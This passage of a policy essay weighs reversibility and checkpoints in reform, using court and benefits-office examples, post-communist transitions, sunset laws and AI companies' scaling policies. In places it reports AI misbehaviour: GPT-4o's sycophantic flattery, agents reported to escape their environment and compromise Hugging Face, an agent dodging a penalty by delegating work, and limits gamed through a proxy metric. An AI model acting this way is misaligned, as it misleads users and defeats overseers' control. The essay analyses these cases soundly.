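independent forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.3. Errors by human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters.

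Those models are now old, but progress may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. The size of the problem varies with the task. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.25 when pairs drawn from 15 open models judged the same claims. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The readings did better because they were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

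Measuring shared error usually requires the right answers, which overseers of a real system don't have, but drills can supply a few. Officials could ask the adviser and each independent model to predict a drill's result beforehand. If the adviser predicts that a region's courts could return to manual drafting in three weeks and they take nine, officials should trust its estimates less for reversals they can't rehearse. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence that those estimates are reliable, because the reversals that people can rehearse are probably the easier ones.

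### Changing the list and choosing the test

Independent models can still use the same misleading list of states, and in the court example the choice of list alone changed the score. To check for this, officials could ask several groups, including people who opposed the reform, to write their own lists before anyone calculates a score. If one reform closes fewer options than another on every list, the comparison doesn't depend on whose list officials use. If the order changes between lists, officials at least know which distinction they need to argue about. A loss that nobody thought to list will still be missing from every score.

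The score also becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to raise it. An agent under attainable utility preservation could keep its penalty low by leaving the work to a second AI system. A department could keep trained staff on the payroll without giving them any cases, or choose which procedures to drill. Suppose an office has 40 procedures, four of which nobody can do by hand any more. Managers who choose five for the annual drill can easily avoid those four. An auditor who chooses five at random on the day has a 43% chance of including at least one of them, or 70% with ten. Random selection is harder to game, but it still misses many faults and doesn't fix a score that leaves out something important.

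On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and released the update anyway.

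OpenAI later promised to block launches on the basis of such judgements even when the numbers look good. Auditors of social change could give experienced staff a similar power to demand a closer look. This would help with losses that no score measures, although staff could use it to obstruct reforms they dislike.

### Who can go back?

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the updated model was not behaving as intended. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. This is unusually good evidence of reversibility, because the company carried out the reversal on the real system. It still had the old version and controlled the service through which people used the new one. But restoring the old model couldn't undo any impulsive decisions people had made on the new one's advice.

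GPT-4o's later history shows that users had much less control. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After users complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 12 August that GPT-4o was back (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

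OpenAI therefore controlled whether users could return to GPT-4o. Users could complain, which worked in August, but they couldn't restore the model themselves. Daily use is also a poor guide to whether a fallback is worth keeping, since a fire escape is worth having even though hardly anyone uses it each day. Low use made GPT-4o easier to remove, and the same could happen to a public office's manual procedures.

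With an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies on other people's computers. After the 2025 rollback, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute noted that OpenAI couldn't have rolled back an open model. This limit matters more as open models become more capable. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

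But releasing a model's weights, which stops the developer from recalling it, also lets users keep it. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who missed it could have kept using it. An auditor therefore has to ask who is supposed to be able to go back.

### A hypothetical audit of a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office moves its decisions to AI over five years (all figures here are invented). Each year, an auditor compares five measures with their values from the previous year, and the office passes if none has worsened by more than 20%.

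| Measure | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Worst yearly change | Five-year change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff trained to decide claims by hand | 200 | 164 | 135 | 111 | 91 | 75 | −18% | −63% |
| Days needed to resume manual work | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 22 | +20% | +120% |
| Cost of ending the AI contract, in millions | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 11.6 | +19% | +132% |
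| Case files that staff can open without the supplier's software | 100% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 52% | 44% | −15% | −56% |
| Public support for keeping a manual alternative | 60% | 54% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 34% | −12% | −43% |

The office passes every yearly review. The minister keeps the same legal right to end the contract, so the legal entry in the five-part reversibility profile doesn't change either.

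Suppose the office receives 6,000 claims a week and a trained caseworker can decide 40 a week. Before the change, its staff could decide 8,000 a week. If the AI had stopped while they still had that capacity, about 8,600 claims would have piled up in the ten days before manual work resumed, and staff could have cleared them in just over four weeks. By year 2, staff could decide only 5,400 a week, so the office could no longer keep up with new claims without AI, even though it had just passed its review.

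By year 5, there are enough staff to decide 3,000 claims a week. If the supplier's software is also unavailable, they can open the files for only 44% of new claims, or 2,640 a week. Nearly 19,000 claims would pile up before manual work resumed, and the backlog would then grow by about 3,400 a week. The minister could still cancel the contract, but many people would stop receiving decisions on their benefits.

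The yearly test fails because yearly losses compound. A limit of 20% a year allows a measure to fall by 67% in five years. To keep the total loss below a quarter, the limit would have to be about 5.6% a year, which is too strict for noisy measures. For example, if public support is 60%, a 5.6% fall is 3.4 percentage points, but two surveys of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points by chance.

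An auditor can catch the decline without such a strict yearly limit by comparing each year with a fixed date before the AI arrived. The auditor should choose that date in advance, because managers could otherwise hide most of the loss by moving it to year 3. Comparing each year with the one before is still useful for spotting sudden breaks.

A fixed date becomes a less useful baseline over time. Needing fewer caseworkers was presumably one reason to buy the system, and after 20 years the law and the population may have changed so much that the original office is a poor standard. Officials could stop counting losses they no longer mind, provided they do so publicly and say who accepted each one. They could also set a minimum for what the office must be able to do, such as deciding 6,000 claims a week by hand. With that minimum, they would have noticed a problem in year 2.

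Drills could test whether the figures are true. If managers picked their ten best caseworkers and 50 simple claims, the office would probably pass even in year 5. Switching the AI off in one town for two weeks would reveal the shortage of staff and files, but some claimants might get their money late. It would be safer to have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims by hand while the AI continued to make the official decisions. This would test their skills and access to files, but not the switch back to manual work.

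### Barring AI from irreversible decisions

Since claims of reversibility are so hard to check, it may seem simpler to bar AI from making irreversible decisions at all. Wesley Shu and Peng Wei propose this in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, along with two other limits. AI systems would have no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons and computing clusters. Their authority to expand their own powers could grow no faster than a fixed rate, ε, without outside approval. Shu and Wei present a theorem that if all three limits hold, a human institution will always have the most control.

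The proof assumes much of its conclusion, since its argument that humans keep control is that the rules require their approval. The limit on expansion has the same flaw as the yearly review. If an AI system's authority can grow by ε every year, it can grow by 50ε in 50 years, and the condition doesn't limit the total. Outsiders would review the rate, but they might approve it each time because each increase looked small.

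The ban depends on knowing which decisions are irreversible. Shu and Wei define them as decisions with a "large expected cost of reversal", but don't say how large the cost must be or who should estimate it. Some of their examples are clear, such as using military force or releasing self-spreading code. Binding adjudication, another of their examples, is harder to classify. The benefits office can easily put right a wrongly refused claim on appeal, unless the claimant has lost their home in the meantime.

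Most of the office's individual decisions are easy to reverse, so the ban would have let AI make them, even though the arrangement as a whole became hard to reverse. Shu and Wei themselves describe how organisations cut staff and let procedures for unusual cases decay until even a provisional decision to delegate is hard to take back. They also calculate that if each of N independent actions has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a one-in-a-million risk per action, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. But their ban applies to individual decisions, so it doesn't limit this cumulative risk.

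Classification is unreliable even for single software tools. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels differed from the hints supplied by tool makers for 118 of 481 tools, and 61 of those differences would change whether an agent had to ask permission. Their system treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. The same default would improve Shu and Wei's rule, because AI could then act alone only where somebody had given a reason to think reversal would work.

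This kind of caution can produce many requests for human approval. In Waghmare and Sufi's test on 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, their main guard would have triggered 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. People who receive too many requests may approve them without looking, and Shu and Wei warn that humans who merely approve a machine's decisions under time pressure don't keep real control.

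The ban is worth having for the short list of decisions that almost everyone would call irreversible, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how an AI system will behave. For gradual losses, the limit should apply to the total loss. For example, a minister might have to approve any change that would leave the benefits office unable to decide 6,000 claims a week by hand, whether that change is one large decision or the latest of a hundred small ones.

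Shu and Wei acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated their model with data. They suggest measuring how often people override AI systems, because they expect overrides to become rarer as people lose control. But people might also stop overriding an AI system because it has stopped making mistakes. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by adding deliberately wrong decisions to the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

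## Do small steps with checkpoints beat bold steps that are hard to undo?

The benefits office in the hypothetical audit moved to AI gradually and passed a review every year, but still ended up unable to manage without the software. Yet many thinkers have recommended roughly this procedure of changing a little, looking at the result and continuing only if it is good. The procedure relies on checkpoints, which are planned points at which a change stops, or officials undo it, unless it meets stated conditions. Better checkpoints might have kept the office from becoming dependent on the software, but they take time, and some reforms fail because people try to do them in pieces.

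### The case for small steps

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that reformers should redesign one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts. If a redesign goes wrong, the damage is limited and fairly easy to correct. Reformers who change everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought sweeping plans require concentrated power, and that people who hold it rarely hear about their mistakes.

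Small steps also suit a society that disagrees about its goals, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He observed that people who disagree about values can often agree on a particular policy. American liberals and conservatives, for example, both supported extending old-age insurance, liberals to strengthen welfare and conservatives to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. If officials compare only a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, they don't have to settle society's ultimate purpose.

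David Collingridge was less confident that people would notice mistakes in time. According to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, so he recommended choosing options that are easy to correct. This dilemma also limits what small steps can achieve, because a checkpoint helps only if the harm appears while people can still correct it.

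In *Reversibility*, Behr (2019) argues more strictly that political action is responsible only if it is reversible. That rule would have forbidden the eradication of smallpox. The better arguments for small steps depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as the court reform can illustrate.

### Trying a reform instead of studying it

The reform had a 60% chance of being worth 40 and a 40% chance of being worth −50. Merging the courts for good was worth 4, and waiting for a conclusive study, at a cost of 5, was worth 19. Now suppose the officials can try the reform, find out whether it works and restore the old courts if it doesn't. Let c be the total cost of a failed trial, including the harm it does before it ends. Trying is then worth

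0.6 × 40 − 0.4c = 24 − 0.4c.

This is more than 19 if c is below 12.5. The officials pay for the study whatever it finds, but they pay c only if the reform fails, so they should prefer a trial when the chance of failure multiplied by c is less than the cost of waiting. If c is 5, the trial is worth 22. If c is 30, the trial is worth 12, which is worse than waiting but much better than a reform they can't undo.

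These figures assume that officials always end a failed trial. Suppose c is 5, but officials restore the old courts with probability r and otherwise leave the bad reform in place. The trial is then worth 4 + 18r, so it beats the study only if r is above 83%. Officials might also ignore a discouraging study. If they were equally likely to ignore bad results from a trial or a study, the trial would always be better when c is 5. The argument against trials is strongest when it is harder to end a new system than to decide not to start it. This is often the case, because a running system has staff, suppliers and users.

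Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, studied a version of this problem in which a government chooses how fast, and in what order, to carry out several reforms. Nobody knows in advance whether the package will help the country or which people it will help. The government can introduce all the reforms at once, in a "big bang", or introduce them gradually, which lets people learn from the early stages and turn back before the later ones begin.

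The option to reverse early is valuable only if the early stages are informative. Suppose the court reform has two stages. Undoing both would cost 30, undoing only the first would cost 8, and the delay from doing them in sequence costs 3. If officials can tell from the first stage whether the whole package will work, gradual reform is worth 24 − 0.4 × 8 − 3 = 17.8, compared with 24 − 0.4 × 30 = 12 for the big bang. But if they learn nothing from the first stage, they will go on to the second and may have to undo both anyway, so gradual reform is worth only 12 − 3 = 9.

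Dewatripont and Roland also found that gradual reform packages may be easier to start, and that the best order builds support for later reforms. Suppose one reform would leave most voters 10 units better off, another would leave them 6 units worse off, and the first can't last without the second. If the popular reform comes first, voters who would reject the unpopular one on its own may accept it later to keep what they have gained.

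The same technique can lead people to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. If undoing the popular reform would leave voters at −5, they will accept a companion reform that makes them 12 worse off, because ending at −2 is better than ending at −5. They would have been better off never starting. An AI adviser good at ordering reforms could lead a country a long way like this, even if people voted freely at every stage.

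Successful gradual reform may also become harder to undo than reform carried out all at once. Firms delay investing when they think a government may soon reverse its policy. In Dewatripont and Roland's model, gradual reform can weaken this reason to wait and so encourage investment, and each new factory that depends on the reform makes reversal harder.

### What happened after communism

When communist governments fell in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, some of their successors freed prices and trade within months, while others took years. Economists still disagree about which approach works better. Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014), in *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, reviewed 137 contributions to the debate and saw no sign of convergence. They think this is largely because economic performance did not clearly differ between the countries that followed each strategy. Only about 15% of the contributors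 worked in the post-communist countries.

The best recent evidence for fast reform comes from a study of 24 countries from 1980 to 2016, *Using synthetic control method to estimate the growth effects of economic liberalisation* (Kantorowicz and Spruk, 2024). It estimates how each economy would have grown without the reforms, using a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier record was similar. Countries that reformed quickly and kept going recovered best. Those that reformed gradually, or started quickly and then gave up, tended to fall permanently behind their estimated growth paths. *Fast and Furious vs. Slow and Gentle* (Sieroń, 2025) also concludes from the existing evidence that countries that reformed quickly performed better.

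A government can decide to start reform quickly, but it doesn't know whether it will be able to keep going. So the fair comparison is between gradual reform and all fast starts, including those that governments abandoned. Countries that sustained fast reform may also have had advantages, such as a capable state, that would have helped them at any speed.

Popov (2007), in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, argues that such advantages explain most of the early results. Across 28 countries, the fall in output between 1989 and 1996 was closely related to how distorted the planned economy had been, inflation, and the strength of the rule of law relative to democracy. Once Popov accounted for these factors, a measure of economic liberalisation had no significant additional explanatory power. China freed its prices slowly and Vietnam freed most of them at once in 1989, yet both avoided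 a collapse in output, which Popov attributes to the survival of strong state institutions. Uzbekistan, one of the slowest reformers, lost 18% of its output between 1990 and 1995, while the fast-reforming Baltic states lost between 36% and 60% in the early 1990s.

Popov's statistics have their own limits, since 28 countries are few for a model with so many variables. Popov also found that liberalisation began to help once recovery was under way. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that fast reformers had better institutions after 25 years. It concedes that nobody can disprove the idea that governments should have built institutions before freeing markets, because no post-communist country built them first.

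Comparisons of economic growth also leave out deaths, the least reversible losses. According to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, the rate of premature death among men rose by 68% in Russia and 63% in Latvia between 1990 and 1994. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* cites an estimate of 7 million extra premature deaths in the former Soviet states between 1990 and 1995. It also reports that Stuckler and colleagues linked faster mass privatisation to higher death rates among working-age men. Other researchers have disputed that link. The Soviet collapse disrupted so much at once that it is hard to say how many deaths slower reform would have prevented.

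A checkpoint that comes too early can make a good reform look like a failure. Babecký and Havránek (2013), in *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, combined 537 estimates from 60 studies. By their rough calculation, a typical reform lowered growth by about 0.4 percentage points in roughly the first year and raised it by about 0.3 points a year in the long run. On those figures, output would recover to the level expected without reform early in the third year. A checkpoint after twelve months would show only the initial loss, and a government that had promised to undo any reform that reduced growth would undo a beneficial one. However, this evidence is about whether countries reformed, so it tells us little about how fast they should have done it.

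### When half a reform is worse than none

Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right at once, early one morning in September 1967. Some changes work only when everyone makes them together, so trying them in stages would be dangerous and wouldn't show how well the complete change would work.

Gradual price reform can give a misleading trial result because people know what is coming next. Van Wijnbergen (1991) explains in *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang?"* that if a government frees prices gradually, people expect them to rise and hoard goods to sell later. The hoarding creates shortages, and voters may conclude that reform has failed before it has really begun.

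Partial reform can also create groups that want it to stay partial. Anyone who can buy oil at a low official price and export it at the world price will grow rich and oppose freeing the official price. Joel Hellman argued in *Winners Take All* (1998) that people who had gained from the early stages of post-communist reform often blocked the later stages. This is a serious problem for Dewatripont and Roland's strategy, which relies on early winners to support further change.

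Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, points out that advocates of big-bang reform sometimes make two conflicting arguments. They say that reforms depend so much on each other that none works alone, and that partial reform may get stuck. But if partial reform doesn't work, the country will have to go forward or back rather than stay stuck. Partial reform gets stuck when it works well enough for somebody powerful. Roland concludes that the order of the reforms decides whether they stall or gain momentum.

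A successful reform does not reliably build support for the next one. IZA World of Labor's *Is the post-communist transition over?* reports that success seems to have weakened support for further reform, while people who lived with corruption and other consequences of reversals became more supportive. If so, when a government pauses after a popular first stage, voters may be happy to stop there.

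Advocates of bold reform use a brief period of public enthusiasm to make the change irreversible. Roland warns that this can lock a country into a bad arrangement. The strategy can also provoke the reversal it is meant to prevent. Galiani, Torre and Torrens argue that pushing reform can trigger a reversal whose costs outweigh the benefits, and that making reversal expensive is a risky way to protect reform.

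The freedom to back out can help or hinder cooperation. If towns can leave a shared computer system whenever they like, some will join more readily because they could undo a mistake, but others will stay out because their partners might leave. Kováč and Steiner (2008), in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems*, showed that an option to reverse early choices can make efficient coordination easier or harder, depending on the problem.

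### Rivals, and too many problems at once

Small steps also take time, which competitors may use to get ahead. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues that if the United States slows down AI development, China could speed up, and that progress at its peak might be so fast that either country would be tempted to break an agreement and overtake the other before anyone noticed. A country that stopped at every checkpoint while its rival ignored them might preserve its own ability to change course but lose any influence over what happened next.

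MacAskill gives some reasons to think agreement is possible. Leaders who are already powerful have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months, and they might lose their power in it. Each country could probably detect the other's acceleration through spying, so it could respond to cheating instead of relying on trust. And a country with a large lead could stop and start without being overtaken. But relying on such a lead would concentrate power in one country, which is among the outcomes MacAskill most wants to avoid.

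His other objection is that piecemeal reformers can't set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. Popper's rule was to fight the greatest and most urgent evils first, which works if the evils are visible and arrive a few at a time. During a rapid transition to superintelligence, a curable disease may look more urgent than a treaty about who owns resources in space, even if the treaty would shape the future for much longer.

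Checkpoints make the shortage of attention worse. Suppose AI leads to 60 major changes in a few years. If each needs a year-long review and a government can run six reviews at a time, the last review will finish after ten years. The government has to decide which changes deserve a checkpoint, and doing each review more carefully won't help it choose.

The objection shows that small steps need a larger plan, but the plan doesn't have to describe an ideal society. Officials could rank decisions by how much the country would lose, and how soon, if a choice disappeared while they were busy elsewhere. The treaty would then come before most ordinary reforms. This rule still needs forecasts, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that they will often be wrong, but the rule would at least direct officials' limited attention to the mistakes that people can't correct later.

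### Reversible steps that add up

In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway through what he called the "tyranny of small decisions". The train was the one reliable way to travel in bad weather, but in good weather people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. Each choice was reasonable and easy to change the next day, yet together they left the railway without enough revenue, and it closed. Nobody had asked the travellers whether they would pay to keep it as a fallback.

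A government can make the same mistake about its own capacity to undo reforms. Suppose it carries out ten reforms, and undoing any one of them would take 100 experienced civil servants a year. If it still has 200, each reform is reversible when judged alone. But the government could undo only two a year, so if all ten depended on the same faulty AI system, eight would have to wait while the remaining staff grew older.

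In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this reasoning to human influence as a whole. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The changes can reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes. Eventually people may be unable to regain control, even though no single decision took it away.

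This argument describes something that could happen but that no society has gone through. Its weakest point may be the assumption that people won't use their remaining political power while they are losing economic leverage. But the evidence that public attention fades makes that assumption fairly plausible, especially if AI keeps living standards rising.

Past safety is also less reassuring than it feels. Suppose a country will pass a point of no return at one of its next 100 steps, and each is equally likely. The risk is 1 in 100 at the first step, 1 in 60 after 40 safe steps, and 1 in 10 after 90. People who judge the risk by experience will become more confident as it rises.

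Guillouet and Martimort (2026) model decisions of this type in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*. Actions bring immediate benefits, but the risk of irreversible catastrophe rises once their accumulated total passes an unknown tipping point. Decision-makers can see the total but have biased beliefs. Guillouet and Martimort find that capping early actions can improve the outcome by limiting the decision-makers' discretion. This supports a limit on the total loss of options, like the one proposed for the benefits office.

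Engineers have proposed a more detailed remedy. In 2003, the US National Research Council's *One Step at a Time* (2003) recommended a method called adaptive staging for burying nuclear waste. In ordinary linear staging, managers follow a fixed path to a fixed end and use milestones mainly to check costs and schedules. In adaptive staging, both the path and the end can change as people learn. Between stages comes a Decision Point, at which managers:

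- gather what they have learned,
- develop options for the next stage, including a return to an earlier one,
- reassess the safety of the whole repository under each option,
- publish the findings and discuss them with the people affected,
- decide, and explain why.

These reviews are mainly meant to stop a series of small decisions, "each made on narrow criteria", from leading the programme onto an unsound path. The council also recommended that the US Department of Energy present a safety analysis for the full amount of waste even if it began with a small pilot at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A similar rule would have helped the benefits office by requiring it to explain, before it moved the first tenth of its claims to AI, how it would cope if the software failed after all of them had moved.

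Adaptive staging needn't be slow, because managers can hold reviews while work continues, but it requires spare capacity, such as extra storage for waste waiting to go underground. The council admitted that the approach was untried and that its recommendations rested on its members' judgement. The approach wasn't tested at Yucca Mountain either, because the US government stopped funding the project before any waste arrived.

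### What makes a checkpoint bind

A review achieves little if the project continues whenever the reviewers fail to agree. One remedy is to end the project unless they decide to continue it. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators reauthorise them. If AI greatly speeds up change, the limit could instead be an amount of computation, so that the checkpoint comes sooner when change is faster.

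Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws and constitutions to expire after 19 years, because he believed no generation had the right to bind the next. James Madison replied that regular expiry would make property insecure and encourage conflict each time the deadline approached. This is a good reason not to make everything temporary, but it has less force for decisions that people have little idea how to make, such as what rights to give AI systems, which is one of the cases MacAskill considers.

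His main example of success is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments created it under interim agreements. After five years they began to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years later. Forethought notes that the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. The renegotiation also reduced American control. But the partners needed each other's cooperation to run a worldwide network, which gave the weaker ones some leverage. Countries that depended on an AI system controlled by one government might have much less leverage.

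Laws with expiry dates, known as sunset laws, have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave the government new surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two. It then renewed those two repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. The deadlines gave critics some influence, most notably in 2015, when Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records as part of a renewal. But most of the provisions faced only one checkpoint, because Congress could remove the expiry dates it had set.

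Expiry dates can end good policies as well as bad ones. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it. Policies often last because nobody is paying attention, and an expiry date means that inattention ends them instead. This is useful when continuing a policy steadily reduces people's options, but dangerous when the policy protects those options, as a ban on secret police would.

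These cases suggest that an expiry date works better if ending the policy is still practical when the date arrives. If the benefits office's contract expired in year 5, for example, the minister would have to renew it or stop deciding thousands of claims. The cases don't show how often sunset clauses work, because legislators choose which laws to make temporary.

### Larger majorities for choices that last

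A checkpoint can also require broader agreement before people do something they can't undo. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, modelled a country that can vote repeatedly on whether to leave a union but can't return once it leaves. The share of people who would benefit from leaving goes up and down with events such as recessions, so a majority this year may be a minority next year.

Suppose the share of people who would benefit from leaving is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% each year, and people value each year 90% as much as the one before. In the model, the country does best if it leaves only when about 76% would currently benefit. If people value each year only half as much as the one before, that threshold falls to 59%. The threshold is above 50% because being able to decide later has value.

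If leaving is usually unpopular and people care enough about the future, the country should never leave. But under simple majority rule, it can still leave quickly. Voters who expect others to vote to leave soon see little point in staying for now, so they vote for whichever option suits them this year. They may do this even if everyone would prefer a promise never to leave. Requiring a large enough majority to leave prevents this by making an early exit less likely.

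Moldovanu and Rosar also found that setting the threshold too low can be much worse than setting it too high. That difference disappears if a large enough margin makes the decision final, whether to stay or leave, and a narrow result leads to another vote.

The argument assumes that only one of the choices is permanent. If a president may soon be strong enough to block term limits, a supermajority rule for adopting them would protect the president rather than the voters' options. Even a simple majority can be too cautious about reforms that people could undo, as Fernandez and Rodrik showed in 1991. Suppose a reform would help 60 of 100 voters and harm the other 40, with each loss as large as each gain. Forty of the winners know they would gain, but the remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them would gain and 40 would lose. Those 60 each expect to lose on average, so they vote no and the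 reform fails. Offering a trial wouldn't necessarily persuade them, because they can foresee that the 60 winners would vote to keep the reform. A two-thirds rule would block it even after everyone knew who would gain.

Larger majorities are therefore best reserved for choices that are much harder to undo than the alternative. But someone has to decide which choices qualify, and a government that wants to entrench itself could label every reform it dislikes irreversible.

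### Checkpoints at AI companies

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that had several features of a strong checkpoint, including a fairly clear condition for continuing and a default of stopping. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

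But Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and on 24 February 2026 it adopted a version that dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a safety roadmap, risk reports, external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May.

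The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Others may reply that stopping alone would only have let less careful companies take the lead. Both views can be right. External review is an improvement if the reviewers are independent, because they could catch problems that the company's own staff would miss. But reviewers who can only report a problem don't determine what happens next, which the old policy at least specified. The episode is strong evidence that a company's promise to stop is least reliable when stopping would be expensive, which is when people most need it.

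Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. So a leading company can at least partly slow down while its rivals carry on. But OpenAI was responding to an accident, and a checkpoint is supposed to work before one happens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

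On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a shared checkpoint. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. An agreement covering all the leading companies would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. But the limits would change over time, so they wouldn't necessarily cap how far AI could eventually exceed human ability. As with the yearly reviews at the benefits office, their value would depend on the quality of each decision to move on, and somebody other than the companies would need to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

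The companies would also need a way to measure ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that developers can calculate for any model on the same text.

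Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay below the limit while its models became more powerful.

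Kaplan's objection seems right, and it applies to any checkpoint that relies on one indirect measure. A better agreement might use perplexity as one of several triggers, along with tests of what models can do, and require a review if any of them crossed its limit. This would cause more false alarms, but an unnecessary review does far less harm than a permanent mistake. The members would also need to settle who could order a stop. Otherwise, the agreement would lack what made the original Anthropic policy attractive, a clear statement of what happens if a company falls short.

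### Choosing between them

People can often choose the size of a change separately from how easy it is to undo, although much of the argument treats bold and irreversible steps as the same thing. A government could merge all its courts on a single day and keep the old judges, buildings and records available for three years. That costs more than closing the old courts completely at once, but it lets the country test the full reform and still reverse it. This is probably the best approach for changes that work only as a whole.

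For the rest, the choice depends mainly on the following conditions.

| Condition | Favours small steps with checkpoints | Favours a bold step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Early stages reveal whether the whole reform will work | Results appear only once the whole reform is in place |
| Parts | Each part works alone | A partial reform does harm or gives misleading results |
| Politics | Early winners want the reform to continue | Early winners would block the later stages |
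| Timing | Delay is cheap, or rivals accept the same checkpoints | Delay would let a rival, or a ruler, close the option for good |
| Control | Somebody who doesn't profit from continuing can order a stop | Nobody would enforce the checkpoints anyway |
| Accumulation | There is a limit on the total loss of options | One open decision would get more scrutiny than a hundred small ones |

The conditions in the right-hand column aren't enough to justify a bold step that is impossible to undo. In the court example, the officials needed to be at least 90% sure of success to act without a conclusive study, unless waiting was unusually harmful. When supporters of a permanent reform say there is no time to study it, officials should first ask exactly what will become impossible if they wait a year.
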